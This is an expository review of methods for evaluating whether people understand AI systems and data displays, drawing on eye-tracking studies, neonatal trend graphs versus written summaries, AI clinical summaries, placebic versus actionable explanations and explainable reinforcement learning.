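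Mézière and colleagues had more success with a different test. They tracked the eye movements of 62 adults reading nine passages of fiction, sometimes with no task and sometimes knowing they would have to retell the story. Eye movements from both kinds of reading helped predict how well people recalled the stories. The result may have been better because retelling a story draws on comprehension of the whole text, while the answer to a single question can depend on one detail or a lucky guess.

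Earlier studies that Mézière and colleagues review suggest that gaze also reflects what the reader is trying to do. In an experiment by Copeland and colleagues (2014), a program predicted students' answers with 79–89% accuracy when they could see the questions before they finished with the text, but with only 49% accuracy when the questions came afterwards. Students who know the question can search for the answer, and their eye movements show whether they found the right place. People with shorter fixations scored higher in one set of studies and lower in another, so a formula that predicts scores on one test may not work on a different one.

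### An experiment with highlighted charts

Gaze can also be part of the system under evaluation. *Gaze-Driven Adaptive Interventions for Magazine-Style Narrative Visualizations* (Lallé, Toker and Conati, 2019) describes a display that responds to what people are reading. Participants read 14 short texts, each with a bar chart. When a participant's fixations on a sentence about particular bars reached 40% of the number that earlier readers had needed for that sentence, the display thickened the borders of those bars.

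After each text, participants rated how easy it was to understand and answered three questions, two about details and one asking them to choose a suitable title. The researchers compared 50 people who read with the highlighting to 56 from an earlier study who read the same texts without it.

| Measure | No highlighting | Highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 71.9% | 74.4% |
| Reading time per text | 56.3 seconds | 60.1 seconds |
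| Rated ease of understanding (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Rated interest (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 3.31 |

None of these differences was significant, but the results differed when the researchers took into account how well people could read charts, which they had tested separately. Among people with the weakest chart skills, the group with highlighting was about 11% more accurate and not significantly slower. Highlighting made no significant difference to accuracy among people with the strongest skills.

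This benefit appeared only in the quiz scores of the people who most needed help, not in the ease ratings or average accuracy. In a separate questionnaire at the end, people rated the highlighting somewhat useful but also somewhat distracting. If the designers had asked only whether it was distracting, they might have dropped a feature that helped weaker readers.

There are reasons for caution. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, because one group came from an earlier study. With highlighting, people with weak chart skills outscored those with strong skills by about 9%, which is hard to explain if highlighting only made up for a weakness. The researchers also excluded 13 of the 63 people recruited for the highlighting group, five because the tracker lost their eyes too often and eight because it recorded their gaze in the wrong place.

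### Where people look when AI explains its advice

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) used eye-tracking glasses with 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers who plan shifts. An AI system suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off, and participants accepted or declined each one. They did this once with a short reason under each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and once without.

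The reasons made almost no difference to what people did or how they rated the system. They accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and rated their confidence at 5.75 and 5.69 out of 7. Ratings of trust, usability and explanation quality did not change significantly either, although most interview comments about explanations were favourable. Only where people looked changed, with the median share of looking time on the advice rising from 19% to 24% and the share on the shift plan falling from 71% to 64%.

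Rollwagen and colleagues interpret this shift in two ways. They suggest in their results that the reasons reduced the need to check the plan by eye, and in their discussion that people took the reasons as reassurance and skipped checks they should have made. The first would be a gain in efficiency and the second a safety problem, but the gaze data fit both. To decide between them, researchers would need to include some bad suggestions and score whether people still caught the errors.

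A third explanation is that people had more to read. Without reasons, participants spent an average of 28 seconds on the advice, 11 on a list of rule violations and 124 on the plan. With reasons, they spent 42 seconds on the advice. Those 14 extra seconds alone would lower the plan's share of the total from 76% to 70%. Average time on the plan also fell, to 104 seconds, but the researchers do not treat changes in absolute time as reliable.

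Another part of the study shows that eye movements can fail to reveal a misunderstanding. Participants saw forecasts of staffing needs with a shaded band around the line, where a wider band meant a less certain forecast. They were almost perfect at identifying the days that needed action, but when they had to find the most or least certain days, their average scores were between 0.28 and 0.50 out of 1. Their comments while thinking aloud showed that many picked the day on which the band was highest or lowest, instead of widest or narrowest, a mistake people make while looking at the correct part of the graph.

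### Finding where understanding fails

Gaze is more useful for finding the source of a problem than for proving that someone understands. Wrong answers in the chart study could have come from misreading the text, misreading the chart or failing to connect the two. Eye movements in the earlier study without highlighting showed that part of the trouble was finding the bars a sentence referred to. Lallé and colleagues then had a specific problem to fix, and the quiz showed whom the fix helped.

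The same approach can work with AI assistants. *GazeCopilot* (2025) describes a system that passes a programmer's eye movements to an AI coding tool, which rewrites messy code to make it clearer. Participants answered more questions correctly about code rewritten using their live gaze than about code from the standard tool. In *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026), people rated an AI assistant's analysis of their reading as more accurate when it used their eye movements (5.50 versus 4.31). That advantage disappeared for difficult paragraphs, possibly because the assistant could predict from the text alone that readers would struggle. These ratings are self-reports, so the quiz scores in the coding study are stronger evidence.

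A record that someone did not look at something is often more informative than a record that they did. A nurse who never glances at the oxygen reading cannot have read it from the screen, though she may have heard an alarm or asked a colleague. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it. These 12 would have needed help recognising it, while any who never looked at it would have needed a better way of searching. Asking the radiologists only whether they had seen it would not have revealed this difference.

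Researchers can also use eye tracking during work that they cannot safely pause, and it can show when people's attention moved as well as where. However, most of the evidence still comes from simulators. Only 12% of the driving studies reviewed by Arias-Portela and colleagues took place in real conditions.

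## Neonatal intensive care: staff preferred graphs but decided better from text

In neonatal intensive care, sensors record up to ten signs of a baby's condition every second, such as heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen. That can add up to almost a million measurements a day. Some are false. For example, a probe that falls off the skin can look like a sudden collapse in the baby's oxygen. The usual bedside display draws each sign as a line over time, called a **trend graph**. *Using Natural Language Generation Technology to Improve Information Flows* (Hunter, Gatt and colleagues, 2008) reports that junior staff give most of the immediate care but spend only about 5% of their time looking at these displays.

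A computer could describe the same data in words. Hunter and colleagues reasoned that a text can leave out the false readings and irrelevant detail that someone reading a graph has to filter out. The drawback is that whoever writes the text decides what to omit.

### Graphs against expert-written text

Law and colleagues (2005) tested the idea on 40 neonatal doctors and nurses, using recordings of measurements from real babies, each about 40 minutes long. Participants saw half the recordings as trend graphs and half as text. Two experts had written the texts, describing how the measurements changed but not what the changes meant medically. For each recording, participants chose the actions they thought appropriate from a list of 18, which included taking no action.

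Staff chose more of the appropriate actions when they read text than when they viewed graphs, and they took about as long with either format. Most still preferred the graphs, so a hospital that chose its display by staff preference would have used graphs and got worse decisions.

### Adding computer-written text

Experts need a lot of time to write such summaries, so van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, added computer-generated text as a third format. They tested 35 staff at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh on 24 scenarios, eight in each format, with three minutes per scenario. Different participants saw the same scenario in different formats, so that no format would benefit from having easier scenarios. Nobody told the participants that a computer had written some of the texts.

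The score for a scenario was the share of appropriate actions a participant selected minus the share of inappropriate ones. For example, if two actions are appropriate and 13 are inappropriate, someone who selects one appropriate action and two inappropriate ones scores 1/2 − 2/13 = 0.35. A perfect score is 1, and selecting actions at random would average 0.

| Average score | Graphs | Human text | Computer text |
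|---|---|---|---|
| Junior nurses | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Senior nurses | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Junior doctors | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Senior doctors | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| **All staff** | **0.33** | **0.39** | **0.34** |

The comparison of all three formats narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). In separate comparisons, human text did significantly better than both graphs and computer text, which did not differ from each other. Junior nurses seemed to gain most from human text, but the differences between staff groups were not significant. Van der Meulen and colleagues also analysed the results by scenario and found stronger evidence for human text (p < 0.005). But the published statistics imply far more independent cases than 24 scenarios can provide, so that result may look more certain than it is.

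The advantage was also small. In a scenario with two appropriate actions, each is worth 0.5, so a gain of 0.06 amounts to one more appropriate action in about eight scenarios.

The advantage of text also depended on the scoring method. Human-written text raised the share of the appropriate actions that staff found, but did not significantly change the share of their choices that were appropriate. For example, a nurse might choose one appropriate and one unnecessary action from the graphs, and two of each from the text. She would have found twice as many appropriate actions with the text, but half her choices would have been unnecessary both times. The text may therefore have led staff to choose more actions without making them more selective.

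Staff took an average of 73 seconds to select their first action with graphs, 77 with human text and 79 with computer text, but the differences were not significant. Van der Meulen and colleagues timed only the trials in which the first action was appropriate, to avoid the speed–accuracy trade-off. As a result, each format's average comes from a different set of trials. If staff reading graphs chose inappropriate first actions mostly in the hardest scenarios, those trials would drop out and the graphs would look faster than they were.

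### An answer key made from expert opinion

Before the analysis, a consultant neonatologist and two experienced neonatal nurses wrote an answer key that sorted the actions for each scenario into appropriate, inappropriate, and unnecessary but harmless. The scoring was objective in that anyone applying the key would get the same number, but the key itself was their opinion. The ward's records could not replace it because they show what staff did for the baby, not which other actions would have been reasonable.

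The formula also involves a judgement about how much errors matter. In the example above, an appropriate action adds 0.5 to the score, but a potentially harmful one subtracts only about 0.08. The person who scored 0.35 chose two actions that could have harmed the baby and was still above the average for graphs.

A more serious problem is that the same three clinicians wrote the human texts. Their view of what mattered could have shaped both the texts and the key, so that readers agreed with them more often without understanding the baby's condition any better. To guard against this, Van der Meulen and colleagues had a computer scientist check the texts for medical interpretation, and they marked the events mentioned in the texts on the graphs too.

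The computer texts provide only a partial check. They did no better than the graphs, and the program had no part in writing the key. The human texts may have done better because their authors also set the key, or because they were better written. Hunter and colleagues noticed that the human texts told a story and the computer texts did not. For one baby, the clinicians described the fall in oxygen, the staff's responses and the recovery in order, with times. The program reported the same crisis as "a number of successive desaturations" over 24 minutes. Having separate experts write the texts and the key would have helped to show which explanation was right.

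Experts may disagree, however. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, had 36 medical students answer yes-or-no questions about patients, such as whether the patient could manage at home. Three students judged each case. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they generally scored between 0.2 and 0.4. Specialists might agree more than students, but if agreement were that low, a person's score would depend heavily on who wrote the answer key. Researchers can limit the problem by having several experts answer independently, publishing how often they agreed, and leaving out cases on which they were split.

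### What the preference for graphs means

Staff in Law and colleagues' experiment said they preferred graphs, which is different from saying they understood them better. A nurse might say that the text made a case clearer and still want graphs, because she can check them from across the room. To show that staff misjudged their own understanding, researchers would have to ask them to rate it after each scenario and compare the ratings with their scores.

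Staff may have preferred graphs because they used trend graphs in their daily work. Familiarity could also lead people to prefer text. Clinicians in *Data-to-text summarisation of patient records* were overwhelmingly enthusiastic about computer-written patient histories, and the paper suggests this was partly because they were used to reading text. Asking neonatal staff again after they had used written summaries for several weeks would show whether their preference was mainly habit.

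There is also less evidence that staff preferred graphs than that they decided better from text. Van der Meulen and colleagues repeated the decision test but did not formally ask for opinions, although several participants said the computer texts were sometimes "awkward" or "inconsistent". Hospitals still should not ignore what staff prefer, because a display can only help if people look at it.

### From choosing actions to caring for patients

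Choosing actions from a list is a proxy task. The list may remind staff of options they would not have thought of, and staff cannot examine the baby. They also give the display their undivided attention for up to three minutes, which they may never be able to do on a busy ward.

An earlier trial tested trend graphs in actual care. Cunningham, Deere and colleagues, in *A randomized, controlled trial of computerized physiologic trend monitoring* (1998), randomly assigned newborns to have the graphs displayed continuously, on alternate days or not at all during their first week. The graphs produced no significant benefit on any measure of the babies' health, including survival, time on a ventilator and development at ages one to four. Yet staff indicated in questionnaires that the graphs had improved their understanding of newborn physiology.

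Both findings could be correct. Staff may have learned something without changing how they treated the babies, or any changes may have helped too little for the trial to detect. The trial compared graphs with no graphs, so it did not test whether text would have helped. Given its result, researchers cannot assume that a display benefits patients just because staff feel better informed.

Better decisions do not guarantee better outcomes either. epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026) summarises a trial in 16 primary care clinics in which a generative AI tool improved treatment plans but not patients' short-term outcomes.

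### AI-written summaries in 2025 and 2026

Large language models can now summarise a patient's whole record, and many evaluations of these summaries rely on ratings. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians rated pairs of AI-written and physician-written summaries and said which they preferred. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, AI summaries of primary care records scored 7.00 out of 10, compared with 7.39 for clinicians' summaries. *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026) asked 16 participants about their confidence, trust and workload.

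Ratings like these do not measure how a summary affects the reader's decisions. In the experiment by Gourabathina and colleagues, GPT-4 turned written cases into simulated consultations and then summarised them. Students who read the summaries recommended managing at home over 30% more often than students who read the original cases, and recommended tests and other resources 20% less often. The researchers deliberately set no answer key, so the experiment cannot establish whether the decisions got worse.

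Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, collected both opinions and scored answers. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure, sometimes with only the health record and sometimes with an AI summary as well. Two team members had made the answer key by searching the records without a time limit. This key relied less on opinion than the neonatal one because many questions were factual, such as whether the patient had had a recent heart scan.

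Access to the summary made no significant difference to accuracy (86.7% with it, 88.1% without) or average time (9.5 and 10.3 minutes). Yet all eight physicians said they were likely to use such summaries, and seven expected them to save time. Verma and colleagues suggest that the summaries might help more in real work, where clinicians are often interrupted and return to a record several times. The physicians could be right, and a study of eight people could easily miss a modest time saving.

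Physicians in another study overestimated how much time they had saved. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot in which 11 physicians received AI-written drafts of discharge summaries. They believed the drafts saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but computer logs showed a saving of three minutes at best. Before the pilot, a summary typically took only 10.7 minutes according to the logs, so a saving that large would have eliminated almost the whole task. The researchers think that checking a draft felt like less effort than writing one.

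The logs counted time spent in the discharge summary, so they could have missed reading done elsewhere in the record. April Liang, a physician and one of the researchers, estimates that a summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes. The physicians also reported less burnout, which the logs could not have measured.

People can also underestimate how well they do with AI. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues gave 20 clinicians and other staff ten cases each, half with the usual records system and half with an AI tool that searches the records. Participants finished about 38% faster with the tool. Senior physicians who did not know which answers had involved the tool judged those answers more complete and no less accurate. But participants rated their own performance about 5 points worse on a 100-point scale when they used the tool. Gao and colleagues suggest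 that people felt less sure of information they had not gathered themselves.

The Stanford physicians overestimated a benefit and the participants in Gao and colleagues' trial missed one, so researchers cannot correct such self-reports by adjusting them all downward.

A larger trial, *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes* (Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues, 2026), found that two opinions about the same tool can differ. The researchers randomly assigned physicians in Norway to one of three ways of viewing patient records, and 90 provided data. One group saw notes from a single source, another saw notes from several sources, and the third saw the larger set with summaries and visual displays. The physicians then wrote case summaries and care plans, which the researchers scored against criteria drawn up in advance with experts.

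Extra notes alone did not improve the scores. Adding summaries and visual displays raised them by 6.5 points (plausible range 3.2 to 9.8). Physicians in that group also felt better supported with information, but usability did not differ between the groups, so an evaluation that measured only usability would have missed the improvement. The trial cannot separate the effects of the summaries and the visual displays, but it supports Hunter and colleagues' suggestion that hospitals could combine text with graphs.

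## Ratings and test scores when AI explanations are made worse

Researchers can test measures of understanding by making an explanation worse on purpose and checking which scores fall. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan. One group of clerks reads that the applicant's income was less than three times their debts, and another reads only that the application did not meet the program's requirements. The second message contains nothing about the rule, so the clerks who read it should score lower on a valid measure. If both groups score the same, the measure is either too insensitive or captures something else, such as whether the message sounded reasonable.

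This reasoning holds only if the clerks cannot learn the rule another way, such as from past decisions. The study also has to be large enough for a finding of no difference to be informative. Researchers can check this with an **equivalence test**, in which they choose a difference too small to matter and test whether the data rule out anything larger.

### Explanations without content

A **placebic** explanation has the form of a reason but no useful content. The term comes from Langer, Blank and Chanowitz's *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), in which an experimenter approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a bare request, 93% agreed if the experimenter added "because I have to make copies", and 94% agreed if the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. When the favour was large, 24% agreed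 with or without the empty reason, and 42% agreed if the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the form of a reason and consider its content only when agreeing takes some effort.

The small-favour groups had only 15 or 16 people each, and *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports two further copying-machine studies that failed to replicate the result. In another study from that paper, people agreed less often when the reason was not wanting to wait than when it was feeling sick, so they had evidently paid attention to what the reason was. These doubts concern why people grant favours, and an empty explanation is still a useful comparison for a real one.

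In a study by Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother. Ten got no explanations, ten got placebic ones, which said the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten got a description of how the app calculated calories and nutrients. Two people without explanations agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with eight who got placebic explanations and six who got real ones. Four of the six with real explanations agreed strongly and nobody with placebic explanations did, but groups of ten are too small to show whether that difference matters.

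The placebic explanations may also have changed what people did. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. Following advice is behaviour, but it does not test understanding, so treating it as a test would have been misleading, as the ratings might have been. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing new explanations with placebic ones, because a comparison with no explanation cannot separate the effect of the content from the effect of being given a reason at all.

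### Choosing an age to claim Social Security

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) made this comparison with 189 people in the United States, in three groups of 63. Americans can start claiming Social Security, the state pension, between the ages of 62 and 70. Waiting raises the monthly payment but leaves fewer years to collect it. Participants read the benefit levels and lifespans of invented people and chose the best age for each to start claiming. The correct answers came from an online calculator.

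After each of ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the best ages to file and how far off their answers had been. One group saw nothing else, and the other two also read a message from an "AI agent", which the researchers had written. For a person who should wait until 70, the placebic message was that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The other message was that the person had a long lifespan and should file later to increase the monthly payments. Shymanski and colleagues call this second kind of explanation **actionable**, because people can use it in new cases. All groups then completed ten more scenarios for bonus pay, without any explanations.

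| Average error | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 years | 3.36 years | 2.95 years |
| Test | 2.87 years | 3.05 years | 2.52 years |

The actionable group did significantly better on the test than the placebic group (p = 0.0025). It also earned significantly more bonus pay than the group with no explanation, but its average error was not significantly lower than that group's (p = 0.07). The placebic and no-explanation groups had equivalent errors, to within half a year. Even the actionable group was far from mastering the task. Its answers were off by two and a half years on average, while answering 66 every time would never be off by more than four.

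At the end, participants rated nine statements on a 7-point scale: three about their satisfaction with the agent, three about their satisfaction with the practice section, and three about the agent's "explanatory power", such as whether its explanations had helped them understand the scenarios. Satisfaction with the agent was equivalent in the placebic and actionable groups, to within half a point. A researcher who had measured only satisfaction with the agent would have concluded that the empty explanations were as good as the useful ones.

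The other two ratings also did not differ significantly between those groups, but this does not show that they were equivalent. The published statistics imply that the actionable group rated explanatory power about 0.4 points higher and the practice section about 0.3 points higher. The gap in explanatory power was 0.3 standard deviations, and the gap in test error was about 0.6. A study with 63 people per group has about a 40% chance of detecting a gap the size of the one in explanatory power. It would need about 175 people per group for an 80% chance, compared with about 45 for the gap in test error.

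So the experiment is stronger evidence that satisfaction with the agent is uninformative than that all self-report is. One of the statements about the agent, "I enjoyed the AI agent", is not about understanding. The rating of explanatory power is closer to a measure of understanding, and it showed the most sign of a difference.

People's ratings also reflected their own results. Those who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice section (an absolute correlation of 0.39) and rated explanatory power higher (0.32), but were hardly more satisfied with the agent (0.07). They had seen their errors and bonuses throughout the test, so they had a good idea of how they had done before they rated how well the practice had prepared them. If a rating correlates at 0.39 with a score on which two groups differ by 0.6 standard deviations, the groups should differ by about 0.23 standard deviations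 on the rating, which matches the gap the researchers found in satisfaction with the practice section. This rating therefore seems to have been a noisy measure of the test score, too noisy to distinguish the explanations in a study of this size.

An earlier experiment with chess puzzles, in Shymanski, Brue and Sen's *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), gave a similar result. After a mistake in practice, the placebic group read that the recommended move was the most advantageous, while the actionable group read, for example, that it used a pawn to attack the king and rook at once. On later puzzles without help, the actionable group scored significantly higher than the placebic group (0.129 against 0.102), but no rating differed significantly. The score combined speed with the number of moves, so solving a puzzle in two moves and 30 seconds earned about 0.129. The researchers discarded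 44% of the test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes, but the share was nearly the same in every group, which makes it less likely that the filtering created the difference.

In both experiments, each person saw only one kind of explanation. People who read only placebic messages may rate them as helpful because they have seen nothing better. People might rate the two kinds differently if they read both, a design Shymanski and colleagues suggest for future work. Most participants were also new to the Social Security task, and experts may be better judges of an explanation.

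### Overlays that mark the wrong part of a curve

Placebic and actionable messages differ in wording as well as content, so people can see that one is more detailed. In the curve-sorting experiment, Baer and colleagues made explanations worse without changing how they looked. Each curve was a randomly wandering line with an added peak (class A) or valley (class B) covering 15% of its length. The random line had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed the coloured overlay, or heatmap, to find the added one. The heatmap didn't show the class, so people still had to work out what to look for in the marked area.

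For one group, the researchers centred the overlay on the correct part of the curve. For the other three, they shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the added peak or valley. Because there was no real AI, they could set the correctness of the explanations exactly, rather than having to estimate how well each overlay matched a program's reasoning.

| Correctness of overlay | People | Average accuracy | Named the peak or valley as the rule |
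|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower with the 70% and 55% overlays than with fully correct ones. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data were consistent with both no loss and a loss of almost three correct answers in 20. Accuracy barely changed between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues suggest that understanding collapses below some threshold of correctness, but people with the 70% overlays were already close to the chance level of 0.50, so their scores had little room to fall. The experiment also had no group without overlays, so it is unclear whether the shifted overlays gave people no useful information or drew their attention away from the right place.

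Among people who had fully correct overlays, many scored high and many others stayed near chance, so few scored close to the average of about 14 out of 20. With the 70% and 55% overlays, nobody got more than 15 right. Worse explanations reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than simply lowering everyone's score by a few points.

Self-reported understanding fell too, but less. In the group with fully correct overlays, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% of those with the 70% overlays and 37% of those with the 55% overlays. With groups this size, the drop from 59% to 40% is on the edge of statistical significance. In a larger study, the ratings might have been enough to rank the overlays correctly, but they were much worse at showing whether people understood the AI at all. About 20 people with the 70% overlays said they understood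 it, although their group averaged 11 right answers out of 20.

### When ratings tracked accuracy

Across the whole experiment, the five ratings had little relation to accuracy. Among people with fully correct overlays, the ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43, but in the other groups most of the correlations were close to zero.

With the two worst overlays, a weak correlation between ratings and scores is little evidence about the ratings. If everyone is guessing, differences in their scores are mostly luck, which no rating can track. A standard formula for reliability, applied to the published averages and spreads, gives about 0.85 for the accuracy scores with fully correct overlays, 0.67 with the 85% overlays, and only 0.3 and 0.2 with the worst two. The 85% group is therefore more informative. Some of its members understood the AI better than others, and the test measured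 these differences fairly well, but most of their ratings were almost unrelated to their scores.

Baer and colleagues also divided the people with fully correct overlays by their scores. Among the 23 who got at least 16 right, ratings still correlated weakly with accuracy (0.21 to 0.33). Among the other 28, the correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.10. This suggests that ratings are least informative about people who have not understood, the group an evaluator most needs to identify. The evidence is thin, though, because splitting people by score reduces the variation in scores within each group, and with so few people a true correlation of 0.3 could easily come out near zero.

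The feedback during practice may explain part of the pattern. With fully correct overlays, the group's average rose clearly above chance by the seventh practice curve, so successful learners had good evidence that they had learned something. The other groups' averages never rose clearly above chance during practice. People in the Social Security experiment could also base their ratings on results they had seen. If feedback is the reason, ratings should be much less informative when people use a system without finding out whether they were right.

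### Accurate predictions from the wrong rule

The prediction test looks like the better measure so far, but only about half of the accurate predictors with fully correct overlays named the pattern the AI used. The table compares them with the rest of that group.

| Description of the AI's pattern | 16 or more right | 15 or fewer right |
|---|---|---|
| The peak or valley (correct) | 12 | 2 |
| A different pattern | 9 | 22 |
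| No pattern, or only the overlay | 2 | 4 |

Prediction and description are clearly related, since 12 of the 14 people who named the rule predicted well, compared with 11 of the 37 who did not name it. But an evaluator would report that 45% of the group understood the AI if they used the prediction test, 27% if they used the written question, and 24% if they required people to pass both. Guessing cannot explain the 11 people who predicted well without naming the rule, because a guesser would get 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time.

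Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) found the same split in a much larger experiment, reported in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. They showed each of 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, some as simple as sorting by likes and others based on a language model's judgement of each post. Participants practised with feedback, then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They also described how they thought it worked, and two researchers scored how well each description matched the actual algorithm.

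People whose descriptions matched the rule completely predicted correctly 97.5% of the time, so those who knew the rule could nearly always apply it. But about 100 people (8% of participants) were right at least 80% of the time with descriptions that matched the rule weakly or not at all. Only 133 people gave descriptions that matched strongly or completely. Even if all of them predicted well, at least four in ten of the accurate predictors had largely the wrong idea of the rule.

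A user can score well with a wrong rule if that rule often gives the right answer. Suppose a feed ranks posts by the quality of the writing, and a user thinks it ranks them by length. If well-written posts tend to be longer, the user will predict most pairs correctly, but will fail when a short, well-written post competes with a long, clumsy one. A high score shows only that the user's rule gives the same answers as the system's on the test cases. Researchers can learn more by including cases where the likely wrong rules give different answers from the system's, as they do deliberately with counterfactual questions.

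Baer and colleagues suggest that some people may instead have learned to match the shape under the overlay to a class without forming an accurate idea of what the AI was doing. They would have learned to use the explanation rather than to understand the system. Follow-up interviews, or asking people to think aloud as they predict, could help distinguish these people from those who knew the pattern but could not describe it.

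The written question also has faults. With the 85% overlays, 17 people named the rule, but only eight of them got 16 or more predictions right. Baer and colleagues point out that a brief mention of "peaks" counted as correct, even if the person understood little more than that. More people named the rule with the 85% overlays than with fully correct ones, so researchers using only this question would have found no harm in the 85% overlays.

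Accurate predictions are therefore good evidence that people can anticipate what a system will do in cases like those they have seen. They are weaker evidence that people know why it does so, and neither ability guarantees better decisions with the system's help. The wrong rule may be good enough for someone who wants a rough idea of which posts will appear next, but not for someone checking whether a hiring program relies on applicants' age, since a program that relied on years of experience might produce much the same rankings.

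The Social Security and curve-sorting tests also differ in whether participants could see the explanations during the test. Shymanski and colleagues removed the explanations first, so participants had to rely on what they had learned. Baer and colleagues left the overlays in place, so their test measured what people could do with an explanation in front of them. The same explanation could lead to good results on one test and poor results on the other.

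### Confident misreadings

Some people in the curve-sorting experiment sensibly described what the overlay showed but were still wrong about the AI, because a shifted overlay also covered an irrelevant part of the curve. People can also draw false conclusions from correct explanations. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues gave 200 people four accurate explanations of programs that predicted disease risk. For each explanation, participants judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of the statements.

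One explanation, for example, was a bar chart of how much each health measurement mattered to a program overall. The chart could show that glucose mattered most, but not whether a higher insulin level would raise or lower the predicted risk. Figures marked "about" in the table are estimates from the published regression results.

| Explanation | Correct about what it shows | Correct about what it leaves out |
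|---|---|---|
| Map of how two measurements affect the prediction | 85% | about 24% |
| Chart of each measurement's importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Smallest change that would alter the result | 53% | 39% |
| The program's full equation or decision tree | 50% | about 27% |

Guessing among three possible answers would be right 33% of the time. People did worse than that on most of the statements that the explanations did not settle, because they drew conclusions the explanations did not support. They rated the map and the chart as the easiest to understand. These ratings corresponded to how well people understood what was shown, but did not indicate how often they would draw unsupported conclusions from it.

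Xuan and colleagues' data support the claim that people can misread an explanation even when it is easy to understand. This is narrower than their conclusion that the more comprehensible an explanation is, the more it misleads. People over-interpreted the map and the chart more than the smallest-change explanation, but they misread the full program almost as often as the map and the chart, even though it was hard to understand.

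People who were right about what an explanation showed were more confident than those who were wrong. The pattern reversed for what the chart and the full program left out, where people who recognised the limits of these explanations were less confident than those who did not. Part of this reversal could be an effect of the answer format, since people may choose "cannot infer" just because they are unsure and happen to be right. However, the least confident quarter of participants chose it only slightly more often than average. An evaluator who took confidence as a sign of understanding would have favoured the people who misread the chart and the full program.

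*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated whether explanations had helped them understand how an AI reached its answers. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that were written independently of the process that produced the answers, and so could not have revealed it. The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was right, the worse they were at spotting wrong answers.

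Interviews in Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi's *Explanation Navigator* (2026) show how such misreadings arise. Nine people without training in machine learning studied three explanations of a program that scored applications for a higher credit limit. One was a set of curves showing how an applicant's score would change if a single fact about them changed. All nine read the curves correctly, then assumed that the fact with the steepest curve had contributed most to the current score. The curves do not show this, because a score may respond sharply to a change in someone's payment record even if their present record did little to raise or lower it. A quiz restricted to what the curves do show would not have revealed the mistake.

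Giving people more explanations did not reliably correct their misunderstandings. Some picked out whatever seemed to agree with their first interpretation, and others ignored explanations that conflicted with it. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that told people when an explanation could not answer their question, and why, before offering one that could. In an online study of 316 people, the chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising conclusions that an explanation did not support.

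## Predicting what a game-playing agent will do

A program that plays a game makes hundreds of decisions in a row, whereas one that sorts curves or estimates disease risk makes a single judgement about each case. Many of the game-playing program's decisions make sense only in light of rewards that come much later. Programmers often train such a program, or **agent**, by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some of the results, and gradually becomes more likely to choose the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Someone who wants to understand the agent may need to know its next move, its overall goal, or something in between.

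### The argument for objective tests

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers in this field routinely leave people out of their evaluations, or ask them only for ratings. Ratings show what people think of an explanation, not whether it helps them do a particular task. They may also vary with the question's wording and who answers it, which makes results hard to reproduce or compare across studies. Yet researchers often declare an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it works for its intended audience and purpose.

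Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure an explanation's **actionability**, which they define as its ability to affect or change people's behaviour. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because it includes explanations that change behaviour without improving it. The empty explanations in Eiband and colleagues' meal-planning study may have done this to people's choices. A test of actionability therefore also needs an answer key or a score to show whether people did better.

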